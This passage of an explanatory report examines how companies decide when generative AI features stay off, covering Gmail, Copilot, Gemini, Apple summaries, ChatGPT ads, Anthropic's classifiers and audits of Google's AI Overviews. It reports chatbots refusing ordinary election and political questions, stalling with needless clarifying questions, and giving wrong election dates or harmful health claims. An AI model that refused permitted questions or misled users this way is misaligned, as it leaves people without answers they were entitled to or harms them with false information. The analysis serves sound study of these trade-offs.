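Safety does not necessarily require unequal blocking. Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On one test, Qwen 2.5 7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with only 0.16% of the harmful ones, while Airavata, a model from a smaller Indian project, refused 41% and complied with 12%. Moving the threshold of any single gate reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both.

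### Between running and blocking

So far the gate has had only two options, which makes the threshold matter more than it needs to. Suppose a search engine could also show a plain link to a reliable page, and that this link keeps 60% of the value of a good run (2, as before) and does 5% of the harm of a harmful one (100).

| Option | Value if the case is fine | Cost if it is not | Best when the risk is |
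|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary | 2 | 100 | below about 0.8% |
| Plain link | 1.2 | 5 | about 0.8% to 19% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above about 19% |

If the engine could only show a full summary or nothing, it would show nothing whenever the risk passed 2%. With a link as a third option, it shows nothing only above 19%, and a wrong verdict between 2% and 19% does the user much less harm. However, queries with a risk between 0.8% and 2% now get the link instead of the full summary. The value of the link depends on the product. Someone who asked about a medicine can use a link, but someone reading a report about a death needs neither a poll nor a link to one.

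A plainer answer works the same way. Al Hasan and Biswas count "safe compliance", a helpful response without the harmful part, separately from refusal. A gate that could request such a response would need to block less often. A caution above the full answer keeps nearly all the value, but it lowers *H* only if people read it. A notice that the feature is unavailable doesn't make the feature safer, but it reduces what people lose from a wrong block, because they know to look elsewhere instead of waiting.

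Human review can reduce both kinds of error. In medicine, *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes software that handles the easy cases and passes the difficult ones to an expert. If a reviewer cost 0.5 per case and made no mistakes, checking all 59,000 blocked requests in the earlier example would cost 29,500 and recover 99,000. A search engine can't keep people waiting for a reviewer. Advertisers can use human review more easily because one person's verdict on an article can apply to every ad on the page, though verdicts on breaking news have to come quickly.

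A softer response can also have the same effect as a block. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), some models answered requests with needless clarifying questions, disproportionately when the user had stated an identity, although the underlying request was the same. The researchers counted these questions as refusals because the user still didn't get what they had asked for. A company that replaced its blocks with such questions would report higher coverage without helping any more users.

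## How do companies decide when an AI feature stays off?

Besides setting a threshold, a company that ships a generative feature has to choose how much of it to switch off. Google once removed a handful of words from Gmail's suggestions, while Apple turned off notification summaries for every news app at once. A broad gate requires little analysis of the input, since looking up an app's category is much easier than judging a headline, but it usually blocks more output that would have been fine.

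### Single words

Smart Compose is a Gmail feature that finishes the user's sentences. In January 2018, before its launch, a Google researcher typed that he was meeting an investor next week, and the tool suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried several workarounds but found none free of bias, according to Ubergizmo (2018), so it blocked gendered pronouns altogether. The tool might still suggest "you" or "it" after "I love", but not "him" or "her", as Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’* reported.

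The cost rule makes this an easy decision. A user who wanted "him" had to type three letters, so *B* was tiny, while a wrong guess could offend the investor if the user sent it without noticing. The block kept gendered pronouns out of the suggestions, but it didn't change the model's association of investors with men, which could still appear in other wording.

Google told Mashable that the block on gendered pronouns was already in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018. Users weren't told until that November, when the product manager, Paul Lambert, revealed it in interviews with Reuters.

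GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had a much longer list. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University found that the list contained 1,170 words, which could stop Copilot from responding to a programmer's text or showing the model's output. GitHub stored the words as hashes, codes that software can compare with a typed word but a person can't simply read. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU's *Banned*.

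In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion thread on GitHub, users complained that Copilot stopped making suggestions on code containing "gender" or "sex", which one of them called "unexpected and undocumented". Both words are ordinary column names in a hospital's patient records, so the programmers affected were often writing code that could not offend anyone. The vendor that blocked the Duchess of Sussex had made much the same mistake.

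Copilot's list was worse than Gmail's in two ways. Gmail withheld only the pronoun, whereas a single word in a programmer's file could stop Copilot from helping with the code around it. Copilot users also saw only that the suggestions had stopped, which they could just as easily have blamed on the internet connection, whereas an advertiser can at least read its own keyword list.

### Election questions

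In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict which election questions its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, would answer. *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023) gave the reason as "an abundance of caution", so Google was responding to the electoral calendar and not to a particular mistake.

Google extended the restriction worldwide in March 2024, and it blocked many questions. Tech Monitor found that Gemini wouldn't answer "how do I register to vote in the UK". It said it was still learning how to answer and suggested a Google search. Gemini gave a similar reply to "who is Donald Trump", according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. That summer, Gemini also declined to discuss the attempt to assassinate Trump, seemingly under the same policy, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

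Some refusals are harder to connect to an election. 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine* reported that Gemini would answer "where is Israel?" but not "where is Palestine?" ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both answered the question about Palestine, though Copilot also included a map of Palestine, Texas.

Unlike GitHub, Google told users that it was declining to answer. By November 2024, it was telling them that Gemini couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now" and sometimes made mistakes, according to Fortune (2024). The people affected were mostly voters with simple questions, and they lost little because they could easily use an ordinary search instead.

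Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's new search tool also declined election questions and referred people elsewhere, according to *Voter's Helper*, an article about the rival search company Perplexity. Perplexity had instead built a page for election information. Google kept its restriction after the election. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025) found that Gemini still declined political questions the following March.

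By the 2026 midterms, the main chatbots were answering election questions. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found in June that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine, both responded to such questions. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced in September that Google would provide polling places and registration deadlines through both. ChatGPT now uses the same supplier as Google, the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Anthropic's chatbot Claude shows a banner that links to the nonprofit's site.

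Better data explains part of the change, but the companies' incentives had changed too. In 2024, refusing had looked like the safe choice. Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss political topics against a model when they test it for political bias. He doubts that a refusal is a symptom of bias, and a chatbot that refused everyone equally would be hard to call partisan. But scoring models this way gives a developer a reason to let them answer.

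### What the open gate let through

The best evidence on how chatbots answer voters comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group. In June, the researchers asked six models questions about ten American states. In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary voter questions were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. The study had a category for refusals, but these three figures add up to 99%, so there were few if any.

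Some of the errors could have caused someone to lose their vote. Meta's model twice gave the date of the election as November 4, a day late. Other answers suggested that anyone may hand in another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%.

An ordinary voter may have gotten better answers than these. The researchers chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the companies' apps.

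Other tests gave very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers in autumn 2025 and none in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a Forum AI study that found at least one error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. In its second round, States United asked routine questions about three states, whereas de la Fuente and colleagues also asked, for example, whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline to change their address could still vote. States United also found that ChatGPT's accurate answers were often unhelpful. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out candidates 89% of the time.

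Suppose 12% of a chatbot's answers would mislead the voter. Under the cost rule, it should answer only if the benefit of a good answer is at least 0.12/0.88, or about a seventh, of the harm from a bad one. An answer about a ballot deadline probably doesn't meet that threshold, because a link to the state's election office provides most of the value at very little risk. For a question about who won a past presidential election, the chance of a wrong answer is close to zero, so the rule favours answering. A gate that covers all election questions has to treat both the same way.

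### Who won in 2020?

Days before the 2026 midterms, Google's AI Mode told users that Donald Trump won the presidential elections of 2016 and 2024, but referred them to the Federal Election Commission when they asked who won in 2020, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) found that the Gemini app named Joe Biden and gave the vote totals. AI Mode also named Biden for journalists who connected through Canada, France, Russia or Taiwan.

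Google blamed "a technical gap". It said its systems verify answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records. The gap affected answers about the 2020 election and the 2022 Senate races. Google fixed the 2020 answer within about a day.

Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guesses that the verification step broke and that AI Mode, unable to check its answer, sent people elsewhere. If so, AI Mode treated an unchecked answer the way Google's ad-buying software treats an unrated page. That default is sensible while a race is still being counted, but poor for a result settled almost six years ago.

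Google's account is plausible, and the trouble with the 2022 races supports it, since a company trying to please Trump would have had little reason to hide those races. But the account didn't explain why the answer depended on the user's country. Either a verification step that ran only for American users or a rule written for them would explain the difference. Many people suspected a rule, partly because Google had already adopted Trump's new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario on its American maps. AI Mode gave no reason for the referral, and as Molloy argues, outsiders couldn't tell whether a fault or a policy had caused it.

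The US government's own chatbot had the same problem a month earlier. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it answered some users' questions about the 2020 election and refused others.

### Every news app

Apple's notification summaries, released in October 2024, condense several alerts from one app into a single line. They soon produced false headlines. One said that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. After complaints from the BBC and others, Apple turned off the summaries in January 2025 for all apps in the App Store's News and Entertainment categories.

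Apple applied this gate by app category, which was already on record, rather than judging each alert. Judging alerts would have required a way to tell false summaries from true ones, and Apple's model had just proved unreliable at that. Because the gate covered a whole category, streaming services lost their summaries along with the BBC, although a garbled line about a new episode does hardly any harm.

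Users didn't lose much either, since they could still read the alerts. The false headlines had done most of their harm to publishers, whose names appeared on them. Readers had similarly blamed the Guardian for Microsoft's poll. Apple's suspension was therefore fairly good for everyone except perhaps Apple, which had promoted the summaries as a main attraction of its new AI software.

Apple brought the summaries back for news apps later in 2025, with iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that Apple now asks users during setup whether they want summaries for news and entertainment, and warns in red that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines". iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported that the summaries turn on automatically, but other accounts also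 say that users are given a choice. Users can report a bad summary or exclude a single app, and each news summary looks different from an ordinary notification.

According to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*, Apple said it had improved the summaries but wouldn't tell reporters how. Ars Technica's *Apple Intelligence news summaries are back, with a big red disclaimer* concluded that the fix was to tell users to expect errors and let them turn the feature off.

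In effect, Apple left the decision to the phone's owner. That suits the owner, who knows best whether the convenience is worth an occasional mistake. It helps the BBC less, because the BBC had no say and is still harmed when someone believes a false headline. The red warning probably helps little, because people see it once, perhaps months before a summary misleads them. The summaries' distinct appearance is more useful because people see it while reading the mistaken summary.

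### Ads beside a conversation

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. By August it had extended them to several other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Japan. The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI has to decide which conversations are unfit for ads. Advertisers have long faced the same brand-safety question with news pages, but these conversations are private.

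The rule has changed slightly since the launch. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) barred ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, replaces "health" with "personal health". Some health companies may now advertise if they meet strict criteria, but their ads still cannot appear beside personal health conversations.

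The one-word difference makes the classifier's job much harder. Under the February wording, the classifier only had to detect whether a chat was about health. If OpenAI intends the new wording to mean something different, the classifier now has to distinguish someone asking how insulin works for a biology essay from someone asking because of a new diagnosis. The two may type exactly the same question, so a cautious gate would block both.

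OpenAI is more open about how it identifies minors. It shows no ads to accounts it knows or predicts belong to someone under 18. The prediction draws on the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the general topics the user discusses. An adult wrongly identified as a minor gets ChatGPT without ads, whereas the same mistake at Meta removes the adult's access to its AI characters.

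OpenAI names the sensitive topics but doesn't explain on either page how it detects chats about them. It doesn't disclose whether the classifier processes the latest message or the whole conversation, how close to a sensitive passage counts as "near", what threshold it uses, or how often the gate is wrong. OpenAI also uses past chats to choose ads for people who leave personalisation on. Neither page makes clear whether someone's chat about a miscarriage on Monday could influence the ad they see beside a chat about holidays on Tuesday.

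The incentives are nearly the reverse of those in news advertising, where the newspaper loses money from a wrong block. OpenAI loses a sale when it wrongly withholds an ad, and the user is more likely to be pleased than harmed, but a person in distress bears much of the harm when OpenAI wrongly shows one. We should therefore expect such a company to block too few ads. However, a scandal would cost OpenAI far more than one lost ad, which may well keep the gate strict while ads are new.

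Outsiders will find it hard to check OpenAI's decisions about when to withhold ads, because users can report an ad or ask why it appeared but get no explanation when an ad is withheld. In March OpenAI described the early results as encouraging, citing low rates of dismissed ads and no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Only people who see an ad can dismiss it, so dismissal rates don't measure over-blocking. They are also a weak measure of under-blocking, since someone may find an ad for sleeping pills disturbing but scroll past without dismissing it.

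### A classifier in front of the model

Some gates cover everything a chat model does. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input gate and an output gate trained to stop Claude from helping with dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. The output gate checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. To train the gates, Anthropic wrote a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content and had a model generate examples from it.

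An early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of real traffic. It also used far less compute, because a light check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier.

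That is a drop from about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests to about 500. Some of the 500 were presumably correct, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so the figure is probably close to the over-blocking rate. This is much more information than any brand-safety vendor has published about news.

An average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate for some users, though, because most people never ask about anything resembling a chemical weapon. If all 500 refusals fell on the 1% of requests that came from chemists and biologists, those users would have 5% of their requests refused, which a chemist would want to know before paying for the service.

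People at least find out when this gate blocks them, because they are waiting for an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it also let users continue an interrupted conversation with Sonnet 4, an older model that it considered less risky. A user who is wrongly blocked then loses only what the newer model would have done better. That may be almost nothing for a chemist with a routine question, but it is more for someone who chose the newer model because the older one couldn't do the work.

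## What do audits of Google's AI Overviews show?

When a search returns no AI Overview, Google may have judged a summary too risky, thought it unnecessary or failed to produce one, and the page usually looks the same in each case. Google handles about 16 billion searches a day, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), and it doesn't publish its detailed criteria for showing a summary. Researchers therefore send it thousands of searches and measure the activation rate, which is the share that return an AI Overview.

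### What Google says it does

In May 2024, Google said it aimed to keep overviews off hard news, had restricted them on queries where they weren't proving helpful, and had tightened the conditions for showing them on health queries. According to the fuller account in Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and where Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google also tries to keep overviews away from highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and to limit them on "data voids", subjects such as eating rocks on which the web has little good information.

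Google had softened its wording on news and now said only that overviews "may not appear" for current events and breaking stories, a statement no audit could contradict.

The rule covers both usefulness and risk. A search for "facebook" presumably needs no overview because the person only wants the site, while a search for bomb-making instructions should get none because the answer could kill someone. The activation rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so a low rate on some subject may mean that Google considers it dangerous or that people search for it in ways that don't call for a summary.

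### Trending searches

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the broadest audit. For 40 days from March 13, 2026, the researchers' software collected the searches trending in the United States in 19 categories and typed each into Google in a fresh browser. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 searches. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government, compared with 26.6% for health and 39.9% for science. The researchers think the low political rates suggest "undisclosed editorial discretion".

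That may be right, but the form of a search made a bigger difference than its topic. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. The rate was 84% for questions beginning with "how" and 48% for those beginning with "who". If Google treated two topics alike, but a tenth of the trending searches on the first were questions and none of those on the second were, the activation rates would be 15% and 9.5%. The actual rate for politics is only two points below 9.5%.

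Search length could easily explain the remaining two points. Two-word searches triggered an overview 3.4% of the time, less often than either shorter or longer ones. Many of them are presumably names, and people search for a politician's name when that politician is in the news. Beauty and fashion searches, where Google has no obvious reason to suppress overviews, had an even lower rate than politics, at 3.5%, though there were only 142 of them.

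A fairer comparison would use searches of the same form, such as "who is" followed by the name of a senator or an actor. Xu and colleagues released their data, so someone could make this comparison. Until someone does, the 7.5% figure is weak evidence of a political gate.

The researchers also checked the overviews against the pages they cited. They split the text into 98,020 claims and found that 11% lacked support, about 1.4 per overview. The cited pages didn't mention most of these claims and contradicted about a quarter of them. Across the 19 categories, the share of unsupported claims wasn't significantly correlated with the activation rate (*r* = 0.31, *p* = 0.19), so overviews aren't clearly better supported on topics where Google shows few of them.

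The gate could still be working despite this result. With only 19 categories, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. Even a good gate might not produce a strong correlation. If Google applied the same confidence threshold to every topic, difficult topics would get fewer overviews, but those that passed would be about as reliable as the overviews on easy topics.

The audit is also a rough test of Google's caution about current events, because a search usually trends when something has just happened. On April 2, the day of the Artemis II launch, overviews appeared on 32.1% of searches, more than twice the average. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although the pages it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around without entering orbit. A rule against overviews on breaking stories should prevent small errors like this one.

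### Elections and votes

In Australia, Google showed overviews on political subjects far more often. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, analysed more than 17,000 results pages from April to June 2025, which included a federal election. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an overview, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Weinbrand contrasts this with Google's statements about news.

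The contrast is weaker than it sounds because the figure covers long-running political issues as well as news, and a summary of the arguments about a tax isn't hard news. Searches about issues also tended to get longer, more structured overviews, while searches about political news and procedure often got leaner ones. Weinbrand suggests that Google may have designed them this way to treat ongoing events more cautiously. If so, an activation rate misses part of that caution because it doesn't measure how much an overview contains.

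The strongest evidence that Google treats elections differently comes from AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit. In July 2026, it ran almost 4,500 searches about the coming elections in Saxony-Anhalt, Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (Reuter, 2026, *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*). It used an interface that gives researchers access to Google's data under the EU's Digital Services Act, so it didn't need to disguise its software as a person. Overviews were much rarer on election searches than on non-political ones. They appeared on 40% to 50% of questions about parties and candidates, and on none about opinion polls.

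The comparison with non-political searches may depend partly on wording, as in the American audit. Wording is much less likely to explain a rate of zero, because even questions beginning with "did", the least likely to trigger an overview in Xu and colleagues' data, got one 40% of the time. Withholding overviews on polls also fits Google's stated caution, since poll numbers go out of date within days.

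AlgorithmWatch also found that Google showed clearly fewer overviews on Saxony-Anhalt's election than on the other two, a difference that no stated rule explains. Google may have had fewer good pages to draw on, but overviews weren't similarly scarce for Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which has an even smaller population. Clara Helming, who led the study, thinks Google is making deliberate choices without disclosing them. Google replied that its AI search features are designed to be neutral and objective and don't appear on every search, which doesn't settle whether she is right.

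Any special treatment Google gives votes seems to have been limited in Switzerland. In Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view*, AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch and the University of Zurich followed a referendum on keeping the population below 10 million. They ran 456 different searches twice a day from two cities, from April 2026 until the vote on June 14. Google showed an AI Overview for about half of the searches.

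Only one in eight of those searches was phrased as a question ("how to vote?"), and the rest were keywords. In the American audit, keyword searches of three to five words produced an overview less than a fifth of the time. The two sets of searches differ in other ways, and trending searches include many sports fixtures and celebrities. Still, if Google had a strict gate for live political votes, it's hard to see how half of the voting searches could have produced an overview.

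The same team had much more trouble collecting data from Bing. At first, Bing returned AI summaries for about 80% of searches, but within days the rate fell to the low single digits. Some of the results were in Chinese or Arabic and had no apparent connection to the search. Hertweck suspects that Microsoft had detected the software and was sending it junk results. Anyone who looked only at the activation rate might have concluded that Bing had introduced a very strict gate for the referendum.

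An activation rate can also stay the same while the feature changes. States United found that around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began to give lists of links instead of written summaries, especially on election queries. A researcher who counted any AI response as a summary would have missed this. The AI's responses said the change was meant to improve accuracy and reduce hallucinations. That is plausible, but a model's output is not special evidence of why its maker changed a product.

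### Summaries that Google wrote and then hid

All of these audits count the overviews Google displayed, and *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) also found some that it withheld. In April 2025, the researchers ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care and saved the code of each results page. An overview was visible on 1,272 pages, or 84%. Another 157 pages had an overview in their code that didn't appear on the screen. The researchers identified these by checking for styling and other elements that normally accompany a visible overview.

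Only some of the 157 pages carried the notice "An AI Overview is not available for this search" at the top. The notice was true only in a narrow sense, because Google had already written the overview and sent it to the user's computer.

The hidden overviews were worse than the visible ones. The researchers rated 16% of them as having low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. They also compared overviews with featured snippets, the boxes in which Google quotes a passage from a single web page. When a page had both, 67% of the visible overviews were consistent with the snippet, compared with 31% of the hidden ones.

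Google was therefore withholding text that its model had already generated, as an output gate does. The difference in quality suggests that the gate was reasonably good at picking out bad overviews, but it doesn't prove that the gate evaluated their text. Google could have checked only the question while the model was generating the overview, and the questions that such a check rejects may be ones that the model tends to answer badly.

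It is harder to establish how many of the hidden overviews were harmless. About 25 had low relevance. The other 132 addressed at least part of the question, but a relevant overview isn't necessarily harmless. For example, an argument against vaccinating babies can be highly relevant to a question about vaccinating them. Hu and colleagues report that the hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. Some may have included it in order to correct it, but the researchers didn't measure how many did.

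Comparing overviews with snippets doesn't settle the matter either, because when the two conflict, either one could be wrong. When they agree, Google protects hardly anyone by hiding the overview, since the snippet shows much the same information.

The gate's record could be excellent or rather poor, depending on how many of the 157 hidden overviews deserved to be hidden. If all of them were harmful, every block was correct, but if only the 25 irrelevant ones deserved to be hidden, 84% of the blocks were wrong. Even then, the gate would have hidden 25 of roughly 35 irrelevant overviews and about 9% of the others, a trade-off many designers would accept. Doctors would have to grade the hidden overviews for accuracy and risk to find out which case is closer to the truth.

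Going by the published counts, a featured snippet appeared on 71% of the pages without a visible overview and 25% of the pages with one. So when Google blocked an overview, people often still got a plainer answer. The snippets weren't obviously safer. The researchers rated 89% of them as highly relevant, compared with 97% of overviews, and found advice to consult a medical professional in 7% of snippets and 11% of overviews.

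A year later, Xu and colleagues found the "not available" notice inside a hidden element on only seven results pages. Google may have stopped sending blocked overviews to the browser by then, or blocked overviews may be rare on trending searches, most of which concern sport and entertainment. If Google has stopped, outsiders have lost their best direct evidence of what the gate withholds.

In Australia the notice was visible, most often on searches about political figures and sensitive political topics. Weinbrand criticises its wording because it doesn't tell people whether good information was lacking, something broke or Google chose not to answer. Molloy had the same complaint about AI Mode and the 2020 election. The vagueness probably matters little to the person searching, since the ordinary results are right below. It matters more to researchers, because a notice that gave the reason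 would let them separate the overviews Google withheld as risky from those it never thought worth writing.

### Liver tests

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading health advice. For example, an overview on the normal range for liver blood tests listed numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could have wrongly concluded that their results were fine.

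Google then removed the overviews from some of these searches, such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". But at first an overview still appeared when the Guardian reworded the search, for instance with the abbreviation "lft". Google said it doesn't comment on individual removals, and that it works on broad improvements when overviews miss context.

The first fix seems to have covered particular wordings instead of the subject. Keyword blocklists have the same weakness, although advertisers' lists usually blocked too much and this fix blocked too little. It also seems inconsistent with Google's 2025 statement that it looks for solutions that help "not just one query, but a broad range of similar searches". Still, removing a single bad overview takes minutes, and building a reliable detector for every question about blood tests takes longer, so it's sensible to start with the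 removal.

Hu and colleagues had already found that wording affects whether an overview appears. They worded each of 157 yes-or-no questions (coincidentally the same as the number of hidden overviews) in three ways, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" Overviews appeared for 86% of the neutral versions, 87% of the "unsafe" versions and 76% of the "safe" versions.

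A parent who asks whether juice is safe wants the same fact as one who asks whether it's unsafe. Slightly more caution with the first question may be defensible, because a model that tends to agree with the question's wording would wrongly reassure the parent. But Google hasn't claimed to do this, and the gap may just be a side effect of how its systems process the words.

### Long health questions

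Eight months after the liver test removals, Google still showed AI Overviews for nearly every detailed health question. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI created to test chatbots on realistic medical conversations. Of the 3,610 questions for which they obtained results between September 16 and 18, 96.4% had an overview.

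This rate is far above the 26.6% for trending health searches. Across the audits, the rate varies widely with the queries researchers used.

| Searches | Source | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending politics searches, United States | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Trending health searches, United States | Xu and colleagues | 26.6% |
| Parties and candidates in three German states | Reuter | 40–50% |
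| Opinion polls in the same states | Reuter | None |
| Politics and political news, Australia | ADM+S Centre | Nearly half |
| A Swiss referendum | Hertweck | About half |
| Questions on pregnancy and baby care, United States | Hu and colleagues | 84% |
| Detailed health questions, United States | Agnoli and colleagues | 96.4% |

Doctors wrote the grading criteria for each HealthBench question. Some criteria describe what a good answer should include, and others describe specific mistakes, such as advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. For 2,065 of the overviews, the question's criteria included an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one such claim.

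The under-blocking rate, or the share of bad overviews that the gate let through, was at least 78%. About 458 overviews contained a flagged claim, and Google showed no overview on 129 questions. Even if all 129 would have produced bad overviews, the gate let through about 458 of 587. The 22.2% figure doesn't measure this rate because it leaves out any answers that Google withheld.

That assumes too strictly that every flagged overview should have been withheld. Some of the claims were merely inaccurate, and a mostly helpful answer with one mistake may still be better than no answer. If only a tenth of the flagged overviews were bad enough to withhold, the lower limit falls to 26%. It's unlikely that all the missing overviews would have been bad, so the true rate would probably still be much higher, and Google's gate was hardly blocking anything on questions like these.

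The grading adds some uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the overviews, and in a check on 3,000 examples it agreed with doctors slightly more than the doctors agreed with each other. But an overview counted as bad if it made any one of the mistakes listed for its question, and there were up to about six per question on average. If the grader wrongly reported each mistake 2% of the time, it would flag as many as 11% of the overviews that made none of them. The real share of harmful answers could therefore be well below 22%, though it could also be higher if the grader missed some or the doctors didn't anticipate every mistake.

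The questions were also much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer, and the main conclusions held. Forty-four words is still a long search, but people now type longer questions into Google, and those who describe their symptoms in detail are probably the most likely to act on the answer.

Another finding seems to contradict Google's promise that web results back up its overviews. Of the 3,481 overviews, 327 cited no sources, and this was more common on high-risk questions. The software may have failed to record some sources. In Switzerland, Hertweck's team kept finding summaries with no citations, which turned out to result from small changes in Google's page layout, and every overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one citation. But a recording fault would not obviously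 affect long and risky questions more than others, so some of the 327 overviews probably did lack citations.

On this evidence, hiding overviews that cite no source wouldn't help much, though a gate could easily do it. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness under the doctors' criteria, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to switch overviews off, or refer people to a doctor, when a question becomes too complex or risky. Their results support this more strongly for complex questions than for risky ones. Overviews scored 77% of the points on the simplest questions, 29% on those of medium complexity and 36% on the most complex. However, the researchers measured complexity by counting the doctors' criteria for each question. Google's gate would not have those criteria, so it would have to predict complexity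 from the question itself.

Overviews scored best on high-risk questions, at 52%, compared with 27% on low-risk ones. This was mostly because the high-risk questions included emergencies, where the answer mainly needs to tell people to get help. Of 413 overviews on emergencies, 95% did so with appropriate urgency. A gate that blocked all of them would stop the 21 or so that didn't, but it would also remove about 392 correct warnings. The cost rule could still favour blocking if a missed emergency does enough harm and the ordinary results give the same warning. A fixed message telling people to call an ambulance would probably be better than either option, since it doesn't depend on the model getting the answer right.

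## How can a gate's errors be measured?

When a gate stops a feature from running, nobody sees what the feature would have done. Judges deciding on bail face the same gap. The court records it when a released defendant fails to return, but if a judge jails someone who would have come back, nobody learns of the error. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The recorded outcomes depend on the judges' own decisions, so they don't come from a random sample of defendants.

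*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) recounts D'Amour's work as a graduate student consulting for a company that wanted software to help with small loans. He could check the software against repayment records where it was stricter than the loan officers, but where it was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no record. A company that wants to loosen its gate has the same problem. If a new version would let through 3,000 requests that the current one blocks, the old logs can't show whether none, some or all of those runs would be harmful.

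D'Amour also points out that the errors a lender can see mostly harm the lender, while the hidden ones harm the applicant, much as hidden errors in advertising harm publishers.

When human judges make the decisions, errors can be partly measured because some judges are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how a stricter rule would have done. Software usually applies one threshold to everything, so this method is unavailable. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this case, in which outcomes are observed only for people whose score passes the model's own cut-off.

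An ad gate is easier to check than a gate on a generative feature in one respect, because the rejected article still exists and anyone can read it and decide whether the rejection was reasonable. When a gate stops a generative feature from running, there is usually no output to review.

### Generating without showing

Shadow generation can estimate how often a gate blocks acceptable results. The company runs the feature on a sample of blocked inputs, hides the results from users, and has reviewers decide whether each one would have been fine to show. A lender can't do the same with rejected applicants, because it would have to make the loans to see whether they were repaid. Google had the outputs needed for such a test in April 2025, when it was sending people's browsers overviews that it didn't display.

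The method shows what the feature would have produced but not what people would have done with it. A reviewer reading the Guardian's article can tell that a poll is offensive, but not how many voters would have relied on an outdated deadline. Some outputs, such as working instructions for a nerve agent, shouldn't exist even in a log. In those cases, reviewers should judge the request alone.

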